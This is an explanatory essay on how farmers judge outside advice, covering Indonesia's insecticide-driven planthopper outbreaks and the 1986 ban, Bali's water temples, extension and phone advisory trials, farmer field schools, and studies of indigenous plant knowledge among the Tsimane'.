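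Insecticide sprays were helping the planthopper by killing its predators. In an unsprayed field, a small bug called *Cyrtorhinus* sucks out the planthopper's eggs, water striders catch the newly hatched young, and spiders eat the older ones. These predators are numerous early in the season because they can live on harmless insects until the pests arrive. Spraying also kills many adult planthoppers, but a female lays 200 to 400 eggs inside the leaf sheaths of the rice, where the spray doesn't reach, and the young then hatch into a field with few predators left.

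Kenmore found that spraying raised the planthopper's survival more than tenfold, and compared spraying against an outbreak to "pouring kerosene on a housefire". The effect compounds because a generation takes only 22 days and a rice crop lasts long enough for three. If ten times as many insects survive in each of two generations, the field ends up with 100 times as many as it would have had.

In a 1991 field trial in Vietnam's Mekong Delta, researchers left one field unsprayed, left another unsprayed but gave it extra fertilizer, and sprayed a third. The extra fertilizer led planthoppers to lay many more eggs, but predators wiped them out. In the sprayed field the predators were missing, young planthoppers soon outnumbered those in the fertilized field, and a serious outbreak followed.

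### What a farmer could see

A farmer who followed the schedule had little chance of working this out. She could see the spray killing insects, but the eggs that survived it were out of sight. When planthoppers reappeared about three weeks later, she would naturally think she needed to spray again. To suspect the spray, she would have had to notice that certain small bugs and spiders had gone, and to know what they ate. Comparing her field with an unsprayed one next door would have helped, but the programme gave whole districts the same instructions. For a few years the government hired chemical companies to spray tens of thousands of hectares from the air.

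Comparing one year with another would have been misleading, because plant breeders kept releasing rice that the planthopper could not feed on, and the insect kept adapting. It overcame one variety, IR26, within three seasons. From 1980, IR36 and two Indonesian varieties with the same resistance gene kept its numbers down for almost four years, while spending on insecticide subsidies kept rising. Anyone looking at the fields in those years would have seen heavy spraying and healthy rice. The insect then adapted again, and outbreaks returned in 1985 and 1986.

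This account of what farmers could see is inferred from the insect's biology and the programme's history, not from a test of what farmers understood at the time. But experts with much better records made the same mistake. Kenmore writes that in 1978, scientists advising the World Bank and the International Rice Research Institute (the Philippine centre that bred many of the new varieties) concluded that Indonesia's biggest problem in rice pest control was making more insecticide available. Ecologists, including Kenmore, found the cause by counting planthoppers and spiders in sprayed and unsprayed fields.

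Farmers did notice problems when they could compare varieties. After the outbreaks of 1986, the government recommended a new resistant variety, IR64. In 1990 a different pest, the white stem borer, attacked rice along the north coast of West Java. Farmers who had kept an older variety, Cisadane, suffered much less damage than those who had switched to IR64. Kenmore reports that both farmers and scientists could see this during the outbreak. Because the two varieties were growing in the same region in the same season, farmers could see which was doing better without understanding the insect.

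### The ban of 1986

Farmers also reported the planthopper damage, though not its cause. Local officials did not want to embarrass their superiors, so reported losses shrank at each step up the hierarchy. Thorburn retells a story, popular among the programme's supporters, that farmers from President Suharto's home village appealed to his brother and the national planning agency then investigated. The size of the outbreak is uncertain. The Bogor agronomists Purwono, Sudiatso and Koswara, writing soon afterwards in *Beberapa Tindakan Agronomis dalam Usaha Mengatasi Serangan Hama Wereng*, put the infested area at 150,000 hectares, while Thorburn gives 275,000 hectares destroyed in two seasons.

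In October 1986, scientists from Bogor and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization took matchboxes of insects and spiders into Suharto's office to explain what the sprays were doing. On 5 November he signed an instruction that banned the use of 57 insecticide products on rice. The instruction (Presiden Republik Indonesia, 1986) defines "resurgence" as growth in a pest population after certain insecticides are used, mainly because they kill its natural enemies. It allows the remaining insecticides only where other methods have failed and pest numbers are high enough to cause economic loss.

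The text does not mention subsidies, although Thorburn lists phasing them out as one of its provisions. Kenmore reports that the government phased out an 85 percent subsidy over two years, and Universitas Gadjah Mada says it ended in 1989.

Farmers cut spraying from more than four times per field each season to fewer than 2.5. Purwono and colleagues put rice output at 26.71 million tons in 1986. Kenmore reports that by about 1990 it had grown by more than 12 percent, while the country's pesticide production had fallen by more than half. A note from the Convention on Biological Diversity gives the increase in rice as three million tons over four years, which agrees well with Kenmore's figure.

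Kenmore worked for the UN programme that promoted this policy. The government was also pushing resistant rice alongside the ban, so less spraying can't account for all of the fall in planthopper numbers. But the figures do show that farmers could give up a large share of their insecticide while the national harvest kept growing. Indonesia's agriculture ministry now accepts the ecologists' explanation. Its publishing house, Pertanian Press (2025), describes the planthopper as a minor pest that heavy, careless use of insecticide turned into a major one.

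The instruction corrected the advice but did not give farmers much more say. In eradication campaigns, government pest observers were to choose the insecticide, dose and timing, and extension officers were to pass on their directions. Farmer field schools, which tried to teach farmers to decide for themselves, came three years later.

### Could farmers have refused to spray?

The advice to spray on schedule was plainly wrong, but it is less clear how free farmers were to ignore it. A farmer who bought seed on credit from the village cooperative had to take the fertilizer and pesticide too. Thorburn reports that in some areas village officials cut down the crops of farmers who weren't growing the latest varieties, and elsewhere the army enforced the use of new seed and fertilizer. But these reports concern seed and fertilizer, and a farmer who had to buy a bottle of insecticide could presumably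 leave it unopened. Farmers also sometimes refused openly, as when the aerial spraying scheme collapsed because they would not pay for it.

By 1990 the pressure to spray had eased. The government officially opposed routine spraying and insecticide was no longer cheap, but farmers still sprayed about 2.2 times a season. Those who went through a field school cut this to 0.8. This compares only before and after training, with no untrained group, but it suggests that many farmers had been free to stop and hadn't known that they should.

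Events after Suharto's fall in 1998 support the same conclusion. The government deregulated the pesticide trade, and within a few years companies were selling more than 2,700 brands, over 250 of them for rice. BIMAS had ended, but Thorburn found farmers spraying more than ever, and large planthopper outbreaks returned from 2009. When a spray failed, farmers generally tried a more expensive one or mixed several together, as one would expect if they didn't realize that spraying was making the outbreak worse. Thorburn's evidence for these years comes from interviews and small local surveys. He also describes salesmen offering prizes as large as a pilgrimage to Mecca, so ignorance was not the only reason farmers bought pesticides.

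So the Indonesian evidence mostly supports the explanation that farmers couldn't notice what was going wrong, and to a lesser extent that they were compelled. It gives much less support to the idea that they had lost an ability they once had. Thorburn argues that generations of rice growing had produced much local knowledge about controlling pests without chemicals, and that the modernizers ignored it. That is plausible, but he offers no measurements of what farmers knew before BIMAS. And since the planthopper had hardly ever been a problem, earlier farmers had little reason to learn what kept it in check.

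### Planting dates on Bali

On Bali, a mountainous island east of Java, farmers did know how to share water for irrigation, and the Green Revolution disrupted this. The rivers that feed the island's rice terraces have too little water for everyone to flood their fields at once. Small groups of farmers have met at "water temples" to manage irrigation for more than a thousand years, according to *Perfect order. Recognizing complexity in Bali* (Lansing, 2013).

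The farmers who share a block of terraces form an association called a subak. *Cooperation, Games, and Ecological Feedback* (Lansing and Miller, 2004) describes ten subaks that draw on one small dam, the Manuaba weir, to water 350 hectares. Once a year their representatives meet at a temple and agree on a cropping pattern for all ten.

The agreement has to deal with pests as well as water. If neighbouring fields lie fallow at the same time over a large enough area, rats, insects and plant diseases lose their food and shelter, and most of them die. Lansing and Miller cite field data in which pest losses were around 1 percent when farmers synchronized their harvests and more than 50 percent when they cropped continuously. But when farmers synchronize their planting, they all need water at the same time.

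Lansing and Miller reduce the problem to a game between two farmers, one upstream and one downstream, who each choose between two planting dates. A field with no problems yields 1. If both farmers choose the same date, the upstream farmer takes the water he needs and the downstream farmer loses a share *δ* of her crop to drought. If they choose different dates, there is enough water, but pests move between the fields and each farmer loses a share *ρ*. The upstream farmer always prefers to plant together. The downstream farmer prefers it only if drought costs her no more than pests do, that is, if

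*δ* ≤ *ρ*.

Suppose the downstream farmer would lose 0.3 to drought if both farmers planted together, and each would lose 0.5 to pests if they planted apart. Planting together gives the upstream farmer 1 and the downstream farmer 0.7, while planting apart gives them 0.5 each. Both therefore prefer to plant together and only need someone to set the date. A temple can do this without the power to punish, because neither farmer gains by breaking the schedule.

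If pests would reduce each harvest by only 0.2, the downstream farmer does better by planting at a different time from the upstream farmer. She harvests 0.8 instead of 0.7, although the combined harvest falls from 1.7 to 1.6. The upstream farmer can persuade her to plant when he does by sending her some of his water. If they split the shortage equally, each harvests 0.85. The threat of pests thus gives upstream farmers a selfish reason to share water with those downstream.

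The game also shows how advice can be right for one field and bad for the valley. An AI advisor that calculated the best planting date for each user separately would tell the downstream farmer to plant at a different time from the upstream farmer, which would reduce the upstream farmer's harvest. The downstream farmer wouldn't discover this problem by checking her own harvest.

### Orders to plant without a break

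In the 1970s, the government legally required Balinese farmers to grow the new rice two or three times a year, on the advice of consultants from the Asian Development Bank. By 1977 the new varieties covered 70 percent of the terraces in south-central Bali. Farmers abandoned the temples' irrigation schedules and, with them, the shared fallow periods. District agricultural offices soon reported "chaos in the water scheduling" and "explosions of pest populations".

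Officials responded with new rice varieties, as they did on Java. IR36 resisted the planthopper but fell to a virus called tungro, and the variety that replaced it resisted tungro but fell to a fungus. Harvests dropped sharply between 1982 and 1985, and in some areas pests destroyed nearly the whole crop. Farmers remember this period as *poso*, a word for hunger and failed harvests.

Lansing and Miller treat this as a natural experiment on the temples, but it does not isolate their effect, because the seed changed along with the planting schedule and the planthopper also devastated Java, which had no water temples to disrupt. Purwono and colleagues' comparison of three districts on Java is better evidence that the schedule itself mattered. In Karawang and Indramayu, farmers who shared a turn of water all planted within a week or two and stopped growing rice for part of the year. Planthopper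 attacks were lighter there than in Klaten, where some rice was always in the ground. The presidential instruction of 1986 called for synchronized planting across the country, a practice much like the one government policy had broken up on Bali.

### A simulation of the temples

During the 1980s, the anthropologist Stephen Lansing tried to warn development officials that the temple rituals were a working system of ecological management. According to the US National Science Foundation's *SBE Nuggets*, the officials carried on regardless. Official reports had mentioned the temples only as a "rice cult".

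In 1987 Lansing began working with the ecologist James Kremer on a computer model of 172 subaks along two rivers, the Oos and the Petanu. The model used historical rainfall to calculate how much water reached each subak, how pests spread between fields and how much rice each subak harvested. Lansing and Kremer used it to compare ways of setting the planting schedule and found that the temple system did far better than the government's policy.

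They also tested whether such a system could arise without a planner by giving the simulated subaks simple local rules for choosing a cropping pattern. Networks of coordinated subaks resembling the real temple networks emerged, and the Santa Fe Institute quotes Lansing as finding it "almost impossible" to avoid growing one. In a later test that Lansing and Miller describe, reducing pest damage could make coordination break down across the whole system, as the two-farmer game predicts.

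There are good reasons to be cautious about the model. Other researchers who reran it found that the subaks' ability to organize themselves was sensitive to assumptions about how pests behaved and how farmers made decisions. Some social scientists doubted that the temples were the new kind of institution Lansing took them for. The simulation shows that a temple network could have grown from local choices, but the patchy historical record makes it hard to establish that it did. These doubts about the temples' origins don't apply to the claim that shared fallow periods control pests, which is also supported by field data.

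The National Science Foundation, which funded the research, credits the simulation with getting officials to admit the harm done by ignoring the temples, but it was probably not the only reason they did. Lansing and Miller write that officials were slowly coming to recognize the temples' importance by the mid-1980s, before the simulation existed, and that farmers had been pressing hard for a return to the old coordination while consultants and officials resisted. The government now supports the temples' role in pest control.

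That pressure from farmers is the best evidence about what they knew. The ruined harvests showed that the advice to crop continuously was wrong for Bali. Farmers asked for the old system back and could still run it, so they had not forgotten it. But the law required continuous cropping, and even without the law, a farmer who refused alone would have achieved little. If he had left his terrace fallow while his neighbours kept planting, he would have given up a harvest, and the pests would have fed on his neighbours' crops until he planted again.

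## Do extension services teach farmers or only direct them?

The fieldworkers who told Indonesian rice farmers when to spray worked much as the World Bank wanted extension agents to work everywhere. *The rise and fall of training and visit extension* (Anderson, Feder and Ganguly, 2006) reports that the Bank promoted its Training and Visit system in over 50 developing countries between 1975 and 1998. Its agents visited chosen farmers on a fixed schedule and delivered fixed messages. Phone services later let farmers ask their own questions, and farmer field schools tried to train farmers to decide for themselves.

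Extension services differ in what a farmer still knows after the visit or call ends. She may have learned that a certain fertilizer exists, or an instruction such as how far apart to plant her maize. Or she may have learned how to examine a crop and work out what it needs, which would help her most if later advice is wrong. Evaluators have rarely tested whether farmers can do this. They have usually asked which practices farmers adopted and how much they harvested, and sometimes quizzed them.

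### Messages on a schedule

*Training and Visit Extension in Practice* (Howell, 1988) gives the main features of the training and visit system as regular training for staff, a narrow set of tasks and regular contact with farmers. Agents learned the current messages at a training session and gave them to contact farmers to pass on, as in Indonesia. *Agricultural Extension Services*, by Davis, Gandhi and colleagues, describes the system as rigid. An agent who kept to the schedule had little reason to ask what a farmer had already tried.

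Some of the best evidence on what farmers got from these visits comes from Kenya. The World Bank began Training and Visit there in 1982 as a pilot in two districts and soon extended it to about 90 percent of the country's arable land. The Bank's evaluators later returned to households that earlier researchers had surveyed in 1982 and 1990. The Bank's *Agricultural Extension* (1999) summarizes what they found.

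Most farmers rarely saw an agent. The plan called for monthly field visits to 20 to 30 percent of farmers, or fortnightly visits to half as many. But only 2 percent of farmers, and 7 percent of contact farmers, met an agent at least once a month in their own or a neighbour's field. Farmers got most of their information from public meetings called *barazas*, which the system was supposed to replace. A speaker at a baraza can pass on a simple message but can't inspect each farmer's crop.

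The evaluators asked farmers about 13 recommended practices, ranging from simple to complex. Many farmers had heard of the simple ones, especially those for maize, but far fewer had heard of the complex ones or of advice on other crops. Simple, familiar messages kept spreading, but the evaluators found no sign that the extension service had sped this up. Farmers said they wanted demonstrations and advice on complex practices, but they mostly got home visits and simple messages.

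Having heard of a practice is a low standard of knowledge, and even by that standard the evaluation's results are hard to interpret. Over 80 percent of farmers who knew of a practice had adopted it, regardless of its complexity, and the evaluators concluded that lack of information was the main obstacle to adoption. But they also report that most farmers who received advice from an agent, including most contact farmers, had not applied it. One possible explanation is that farmers are more likely to remember hearing of a practice if they already use it.

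In 1996 the Bank suspended its payments, and the shortage of money seriously disrupted field work for almost the whole year. Evaluators later asked farmers about the disruption, and 60 percent of contact farmers and 88 percent of other farmers said they had noticed no change. The suspension was close to an accidental experiment in removing an advisor, but it is weak evidence about dependence because most of these farmers had barely been using the service and nobody compared their decisions before and after.

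The evaluators also found no significant effect on farm productivity. Bindlish and Evenson had earlier used the 1990 survey and reported very high returns from the same programme. Gautam and Anderson re-examined that work in *Reconsidering the Evidence on Returns to T&V Extension in Kenya* (1999) and found that data errors and the choice of statistical model greatly affected the results. In the full evaluation, *Agricultural Extension* (2000), Gautam thinks the programme probably helped farmers in its first few years but that the benefit didn't last.

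Governments gave up Training and Visit mainly because they could not afford it. ODI's *Public Sector Agricultural Extension* (1994) already described the program's running costs as unsustainable, and Anderson and colleagues attribute its disappearance chiefly to the gap between those costs and domestic budgets. Kenyan farmers were willing to pay for advice, but much less than the government was spending, and they wanted fewer visits.

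So the system's failure is only weak evidence about visits as a way of teaching. The World Bank evaluators point out that frequent meetings in a farmer's own field are well suited to complicated advice about that field. But agents in Kenya seldom held such meetings, and the service kept concentrating on messages simple enough to broadcast by radio.

### A telephone line in Gujarat

Phone services can reach farmers whom agents rarely visit. Avaaj Otalo, a voice service in the Indian state of Gujarat, let farmers call a free hotline and record a question. Agronomists at the Development Support Centre, a local charity, recorded an answer for that farmer. Callers could also listen to other farmers' questions and the replies. The service phoned farmers every week with a recorded message about the weather and their crops.

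Human agronomists wrote the advice, but for farmers the service was much like an AI advisor. Farmers could ask about their own problems whenever they liked, and the agronomists answered without ever seeing their fields.

In *'Mobile'ising Agricultural Advice*, Cole and Fernando (2020) tested the service for two years on 1,200 cotton-growing households with mobile phones in 40 villages. A scratch-card lottery gave 400 households free use of the service and another 400 free use plus a yearly training session of about two and a half hours. The remaining 400 got neither. The training made little difference, so the main results combine the two groups that had the service.

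Nearly 90 percent of farmers with access to the service called at least once, and 40 percent asked a question. On average they made 22 calls and spent almost seven hours on the service, including the weekly messages. The top 10 percent of users accounted for 70 percent of the time. More than half of the questions were about pests.

Farmers' trust in farming information from mobile phones also rose, from nearly 0 to more than 6 on a 10-point scale. They became more likely to buy recommended cotton seed, and their total spending on inputs went up by about 8 percent.

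This trust probably did not come from seeing better harvests. Cole and Fernando found no clear improvement in yields or profits, although their study could reliably detect only a yield gain of 11.5 percent or more. If a comparison of over a thousand households couldn't establish whether the advice raised yields, a single farmer with six acres had little chance of finding out. Farmers may have trusted the service because they already trusted the charity, because the answers sounded sensible, or because the advice helped in ways they could see sooner, such as killing a pest.

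Farmers relied less on dealers for pesticide advice, which was probably good for them. Cole and Fernando audited 36 dealers near the study area and found that they rarely tailored their advice to the farmer's problem. Many recommended pesticides that no longer worked on the main cotton pests. The dealers also earned commissions on what they sold.

Farmers also relied less on their own experience when choosing fertilizer, but this is thin evidence of deskilling. The drop was statistically significant only for fertilizer on cumin, a secondary crop, and only in the survey after one year. The survey also asked farmers to name their most important source of information, so a farmer who switched her answer to the phone had to stop naming another source, even if she had forgotten nothing.

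### Did the callers learn anything?

In each survey, farmers answered 44 basic questions about agriculture. At the start, the comparison group got about 14 (32 percent) right. Published accounts differ on whether the phone service improved scores. Cole and Fernando report some evidence of a 3 percent gain. J-PAL, a research network that promotes randomized trials, says in its summary *Mobile Phone-Based Extension Services and Agricultural Advice for Cotton Farmers in Gujarat* that knowledge did not improve, and calls the service "advisory, rather than educational".

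Both accounts describe the same trial. In the main analysis, farmers with the service answered 0.35 more questions correctly than farmers without it, with a standard error of 0.232. The 95 percent confidence interval is therefore

0.35 ± 1.96 × 0.232, or about −0.1 to 0.8 questions.

That range includes zero, so the gain is not statistically significant. Farmers in the comparison group could have picked up advice from friends who had the service, so Cole and Fernando adjusted for how many of each farmer's friends had it. The estimate rose to 0.43 questions, which is 3 percent of the starting score and significant at the lenient 10 percent level. But they had tested many outcomes, which made it more likely that one would look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, the gain was no longer close to significant.

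J-PAL's statement fits the main analysis, while the 3 percent figure comes from the adjusted one. "Did not improve" is a little too strong, since the data are also compatible with a small gain. The disagreement hardly matters in practice, because even at the top of the range, two years of access taught the average farmer to answer less than one more question correctly out of 44.

The quiz may have missed some learning because it covered general farming facts, while the agronomists answered questions about particular fields. A farmer who learned why her cotton was wilting might have scored no better. Use of the service also fell after the first six months, apart from jumps at sowing and harvest. Cole and Fernando suggest that farmers had built up knowledge and needed less help, but the farmers may instead have lost interest.

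A better test would have been to withdraw the service and see how well farmers judged problems without it. Cole and Fernando came close to setting this up. When the free service ended, they offered farmers a nine-month subscription at a randomly set price. If two farmers were each willing to pay up to 140 rupees (about $2.30), one might be offered a price of 90 and keep the service, while the other was offered 190 and lost it. Comparing such farmers a season later would have shown how people managed without the advice they were used to. Cole and Fernando used the sale to measure demand instead, and no trial since appears to have withdrawn a phone service to test farmers' unaided judgment.

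### Text messages, field days and apps

Other trials suggest that digital advice is better for making farmers aware that something exists than for teaching them more about what they already use.

*Evaluating agricultural information dissemination in western Kenya* (Fabregas, Kremer and colleagues, 2017) studied maize growers on acidic soils. More than half had never heard of agricultural lime, which reduces acidity, and fewer than 10 percent had heard of Mavuno, a fertilizer that government researchers recommended for such soils. One group of farmers got text messages all season. Another was invited to a field day, where farmers could look at demonstration plots and talk to extension agents and others. The rest served as a comparison group.

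Farmers invited to the field day became more aware of Mavuno and changed their beliefs about how profitable it was. The text messages had no consistent effect on knowledge or on what farmers used. The field days and the messages also differed in content, so the trial can't show whether farmers learn more from seeing a plot than from reading a text message.

When Fabregas and colleagues gave everyone a discount coupon for farm supplies, farmers from the field-day group were more likely to spend it on a different fertilizer, DAP, which almost all of them had used before. The field day had somehow changed what they bought without changing their awareness of DAP or their stated beliefs about it, which is closer to directing than to teaching.

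A more recent trial in northern India had better results. *Phygital extension drives climate-resilient smallholder transitions* (2026) followed 1,760 households in 160 villages between 2023 and 2025. Some villages got an advisory app that farmers used themselves, some got an agent who used it for them, and some got a mixture. Awareness and adoption of soil and water conservation rose more among farmers who used the app, directly or through an agent, than among farmers in comparison villages. The gains were mostly in less familiar practices, such as building earth banks to catch water or planting tree belts, and the app added little for well-known ones, such as rotating crops and spreading manure.

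Learning from an app that a practice exists is useful, especially for farmers whom no agent visits, but such awareness is a poor measure of the ability to check advice. A farmer who has learned from an app about tree belts may still not know whether one would help on her land. If the app wrongly recommends one, she has only the app's own information to check the recommendation against.

### A morning at a field school

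The farmer field schools that followed Indonesia's planthopper outbreaks typically met once a week for 8 to 12 weeks (Feder, Murgai and Quizon, *Sending Farmers Back to School*, 2003).

The group meets beside a rice field with at least two plots. Farmers manage one in the usual local way, which may include routine spraying, and the other according to what they decide at each meeting. In the morning they split into small teams and examine plants at several spots in the field. They count the insects and spiders on each plant and note the leaf colour, weeds, water depth and weather. They also collect any insect they don't recognize.

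Each team then makes a large drawing of what it found. The rice plant goes in the middle, with the pests on one side and the animals that eat them on the other. Farmers who can't read well can take part, and everyone has to decide which side an insect belongs on. If nobody knows, the facilitator is supposed to ask questions rather than give the answer. Farmers may put the insect in a jar or cage with a planthopper and see whether it eats the planthopper or the rice.

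One member of each team presents the drawing, and the others question it. They might point out that there are plenty of planthoppers but also plenty of spiders. The group then decides whether to drain the field, weed, spray or do nothing that week. At the next meeting they can see whether the decision was good. At the end of the season they compare the harvests and costs of the two plots.

This is good practice for checking advice, because the farmers look at the plants before hearing anyone's conclusion, give reasons, and find out what happened. The second plot also gives them a comparison that farmers under Indonesia's earlier rice programme lacked. Results from one field in one season may still mislead them about yields, since harvests vary for other reasons, but they can see for themselves that spiders eat planthoppers.

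Feder and colleagues quote a description of the intended graduates as "confident pest experts, self-teaching experimenters, and effective trainers of other farmers".

### Did it work?

Field schools spread quickly. Waddington and White (2014), in *Farmer field schools*, estimate that the schools had trained 12 million farmers in over 90 countries. The systematic review they summarize, which covered more than 500 documents, found that farmers who attended generally knew more afterwards. A brief from 3ie (2021), an organization that funds evaluations of development programmes, also reports gains in knowledge from every type of curriculum, with the largest from pest management.

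The full review, *Farmer Field Schools for Improving Farming Practices and Farmer Outcomes* (Waddington, Snilstveit and colleagues, 2014), also estimated effects on farming. Participants in schools that taught pest management used 17 percent less pesticide on average, and participants' yields were 13 percent higher. These figures probably overstate the schools' effects. None of the studies assigned whole villages to field schools at random, and Waddington and White note that studies with a high risk of bias found larger effects than more careful ones.

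Comparing the harvests of farmers who attended a field school with those of farmers who did not is likely to mislead, because the attendees might have had better harvests without any training. In Indonesia, officials chose accessible villages with active farmers' groups, and in the early years they invited the more affluent and better-informed farmers.

Feder and colleagues tried to deal with this by looking at how the same farms changed. They used surveys of Javanese rice growers from 1991 and 1999, covering 112 households that had attended a field school between those years, 156 neighbouring households that had not, and 52 in villages with no school. In simplified form, their model of a farm's yield *Y* is

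ln(*Y*₁₉₉₉ / *Y*₁₉₉₁) = *αB* + *gA* + effects of other changes in the farm and village,

where *B* is the number of seasons before the school arrived and *A* is the number of seasons since. Yields grow at a rate *α* without a school and at a rate *g* afterwards, and *g* can differ between graduates and their neighbours. If yields would normally grow by 1 percent a season and training raised this to 2 percent, a farmer trained eight seasons ago would now be about 8 percent ahead. Because the model compares each farm with its own past, permanent advantages such as good soil drop out.

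They found no significant effect on yields or pesticide use, either for graduates or for their neighbours.

Critics responded that the result might depend on the model. *Does sending farmers back to school have an impact?* examined the conflict between this finding and the many favourable case studies, and an earlier version reanalysed the Indonesian data with a modified model and a method that accounts for farm location. But the comparison group had only 52 households in five villages, so a modest benefit would have been easy to miss whatever the model. The 1986 ban may also have left less spraying to cut.

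It is also possible that the early schools worked but the mass-produced ones did not. Waddington and White find that the good results come mostly from small pilots, with no evidence of benefits from large national programmes that ran for years. A facilitator has to know insects and be willing to let farmers argue their way to an answer. Such people are hard to find, and officials used to giving instructions often went on giving them. Many programmes became much like the old "chalk and talk" lectures, so a farmer could graduate from a field school without having done much of what made it different.

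This seems the most plausible way to reconcile the evidence, but it is not proven. The pilots also had weaker evaluations, so some of their apparent success may not have been real.

### Why the neighbours didn't learn

Indonesia could not put every rice farmer through a field school, so it counted on graduates to teach others and hoped knowledge would spread through villages at little extra cost. By 1999 the country had trained more than 500,000 farmers, and over 20,000 had taken a further course to become trainers.

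What graduates learned mostly did not spread to their neighbours. Feder and colleagues found no significant effect on neighbours, and Waddington and White reach the same conclusion about pest management across the wider evidence. They think this is because farmers need to experience the new methods themselves and see how they compare with their usual ones. A graduate can tell her neighbour not to spray this week, but it is much harder to convey in a chat what she learned from weeks of counting, which the neighbour would need to decide about next week.

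Farming knowledge seems to spread less easily the more understanding it requires. Seed choices spread through the villages of Warangal in a season because copying a brand name takes no understanding. Extension agents in Kenya could announce a planting distance at a public meeting, but nobody has found a comparably cheap way to teach large numbers of farmers to judge a rice field.

### Reach against learning

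This makes field schools expensive. Waddington and White think they are unlikely to be cost-effective compared with ordinary extension. They say field schools might be a better way to empower poor farmers, but there is little evidence for this. The yearly training session in the Gujarat trial cost about $8.50 per farmer. At that price, a field school's 8 to 12 meetings would cost roughly $68 to $102 per farmer, though meetings in the farmers' own village should be cheaper.

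Phone advice costs a fraction of that. Avaaj Otalo cost about $10 per farmer per year during the trial, and Cole and Fernando put the cost of a similar service for almost 600,000 farmers in the state of Odisha at about $2. A nonprofit that Cole helped found runs the Odisha service and, by the end of 2019, was reaching more than 3.5 million farmers in eight countries, according to J-PAL. Field schools had taken about 25 years to reach 12 million. AI systems such as Farmer.Chat can also remove the cost of having an agronomist record each answer.

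Cheap advice can be worthwhile even if its effect is small. Cole and Fernando cite a review of six studies that found digital advice raised yields by about 4 percent on average, with a confidence interval from 0 to 8 percent. They calculate that a gain of that size would have earned a Gujarat cotton grower about $77 a year after paying for extra inputs. A ministry that has a fixed budget and cares about this year's harvest would be sensible to choose advice by phone.

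The case for paying to teach farmers depends on how often the advice is wrong and whether anyone else would notice. Farmers who have learned from their own work can sometimes catch a bad recommendation without any schooling. A J-PAL review of extension trials describes seaweed farmers on Bali who kept to their traditional amounts and spacing when a local charity recommended something else. The charity's method would have raised their yields but lowered their profits. The farmers knew their costs, and the charity had apparently focused on yield when it should have focused on profit.

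A good field school teaches rice farmers the knowledge that would help them most in deciding whether to spray. But no study seems to have tested whether graduates can tell good recommendations from bad ones. They probably can do so more often than untrained farmers, since they score better on quizzes, but nobody knows how much more often.

Researchers also asked whether the graduates' neighbours had learned to manage pests, but a village may not need them to. A farmer who doubts the advice on her phone about planthoppers could show the plant to a neighbour who had been to a field school, without learning to count spiders herself. If people do this, training a few farmers in each village might protect many more users of a cheap phone service. That would depend on the graduates keeping up their skills and on their neighbours doubting the advice enough to ask.

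## Does indigenous knowledge disappear when outside tools and advice arrive?

A village can get by with only a few people who understand its pests, as long as someone is learning from them. Many indigenous and farming communities have depended on such people for generations. Since the 1990s, researchers have studied whether local knowledge of plants, animals and weather survives the arrival of roads, schools, shops and machines. Most report that it is disappearing, but very few measured it at two different times to see whether it had changed.

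### Testing what people know

Outsiders who want to test local knowledge usually don't know the right answers. Many therefore use cultural consensus analysis, which treats the community's most common answer to each question as correct and scores people by how often they give it.

Researchers have repeatedly tested the Tsimane', about 17,000 people who farm, hunt, fish and gather plants in the Bolivian Amazon. *Adult knowledge of wild plants* (Godoy, Huanca and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical set of tests. Adults answered ten multiple-choice questions, such as whether the mahogany tree has white flowers. They also said which of 19 wild plants they knew and what each was good for. To measure practical skill, researchers asked which of 18 goods, such as dugout canoes, people could make and which they owned. They also walked around home gardens with couples, who pointed out the medicinal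 plants. Most of these skill scores are self-reported, since researchers did not watch people make the goods.

Tests of knowledge and tests of skill can give unrelated results. In a 2005 survey of Tsimane' adults, scores for knowing what plants are used for had almost no correlation with scores for having used them (correlations of 0.006 among women and 0.003 among men). Kightley, Reyes-García and colleagues (2013), in *An empirical comparison of knowledge and skill*, suggest that confusing knowledge with skill may explain some of the field's conflicting results.

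Ideally, researchers would detect a loss by giving the same test in the same community years apart. This is slow and expensive, so they often compare old and young people at a single date instead. Others compare places. Saynes-Vásquez, Caballero and colleagues (*Cultural change and loss of ethnoecological knowledge among the Isthmus Zapotecs*, 2013) showed dried plants to 300 men in three Mexican municipalities that had modernized to different degrees.

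### Old people have had longer to learn

Suppose everyone in a village can use four medicinal plants at age 20 and learns one more every ten years. A researcher who visits once will find that 60-year-olds can use eight plants and 20-year-olds only four. The village has lost no knowledge, because the young people are just less experienced, but it will look as if half has disappeared in 40 years.

The 2005 Tsimane' survey asked people whether they had ever used each of 12 plants for a particular purpose. Women born before 1950 reported using 6.6 of the plants on average, compared with 4.0 for women born from 1970 onwards. Among men, the figures were 6.4 and 4.6. But the number of things a person has ever done can only rise with age, so older people were bound to have an advantage.

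Godoy, Reyes-García and colleagues (2009), in *Long-term (secular) change of ethnobotanical knowledge of useful plants*, tried to separate the effect of a person's age from the effect of when he or she was born. Their working paper, *Does modernization erode the secular trend of indigenous knowledge?*, gives the method. In simplified form, the model is

ln(*K*) = *a* + *b* × age + *c*(birth decade),

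where *K* is a person's score, *b* is what people gain by growing older, and *c* is the difference between generations. A real loss would show up as a lower *c* for people born later. Once the model included age, the differences between birth decades were no longer statistically significant.

This is weaker evidence against a loss than it sounds. In a single survey, anyone's age is 2005 minus their year of birth, so the model can separate the effects of age and birth decade only by comparing people of different ages born in the same decade. This makes its estimates imprecise, and it could easily miss a real decline. The scores for knowing plant uses are more reassuring, because they barely differed between generations even before adjustment. But the researchers acknowledge that a test based on the most common answers may pick out the knowledge that is slowest to change.

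### Measuring twice

*Evidence of traditional knowledge loss among a contemporary indigenous society* (Reyes-García, Gueze and colleagues, 2013) found a loss between surveys of 1,151 Tsimane' from 2000 and 2009. The number of plant uses that adults reported fell by 9 percent among women, by more among men, and by 26 percent among people living near towns, or about 1 to 3 percent a year. A simulation indicated that chance could not explain the changes.

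The two surveys sampled different people and measured what they said about plants rather than what they could do with them. But comparing two surveys avoids the main problem of comparing old people with young people, so a real decline in some plant knowledge is likely.

Knowledge of some plants declined more than knowledge of others. In a survey of 651 Tsimane' men in 2008 and 2009, men born later knew less about medicinal and edible plants than men born earlier, even after the researchers allowed for age. They knew as much or more about plants used for firewood, canoes and houses. Gómez-Baggethun and Reyes-García (2013), in *Reinterpreting change in traditional ecological knowledge*, think this is because the Tsimane' were settling in permanent villages and building larger houses that had to last.

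To estimate the harm such losses might do, Godoy and colleagues (2024) measured adults' knowledge and skills in 13 villages and then followed their families' health until 2010. Children's weight had little to do with how much the adults knew about plants. But the results imply that if households lost certain practical skills completely, the share of their girls with severely stunted growth would rise from 5 percent to between 13 and 20 percent. These figures are extrapolated from differences between households, which may also have differed in other ways.

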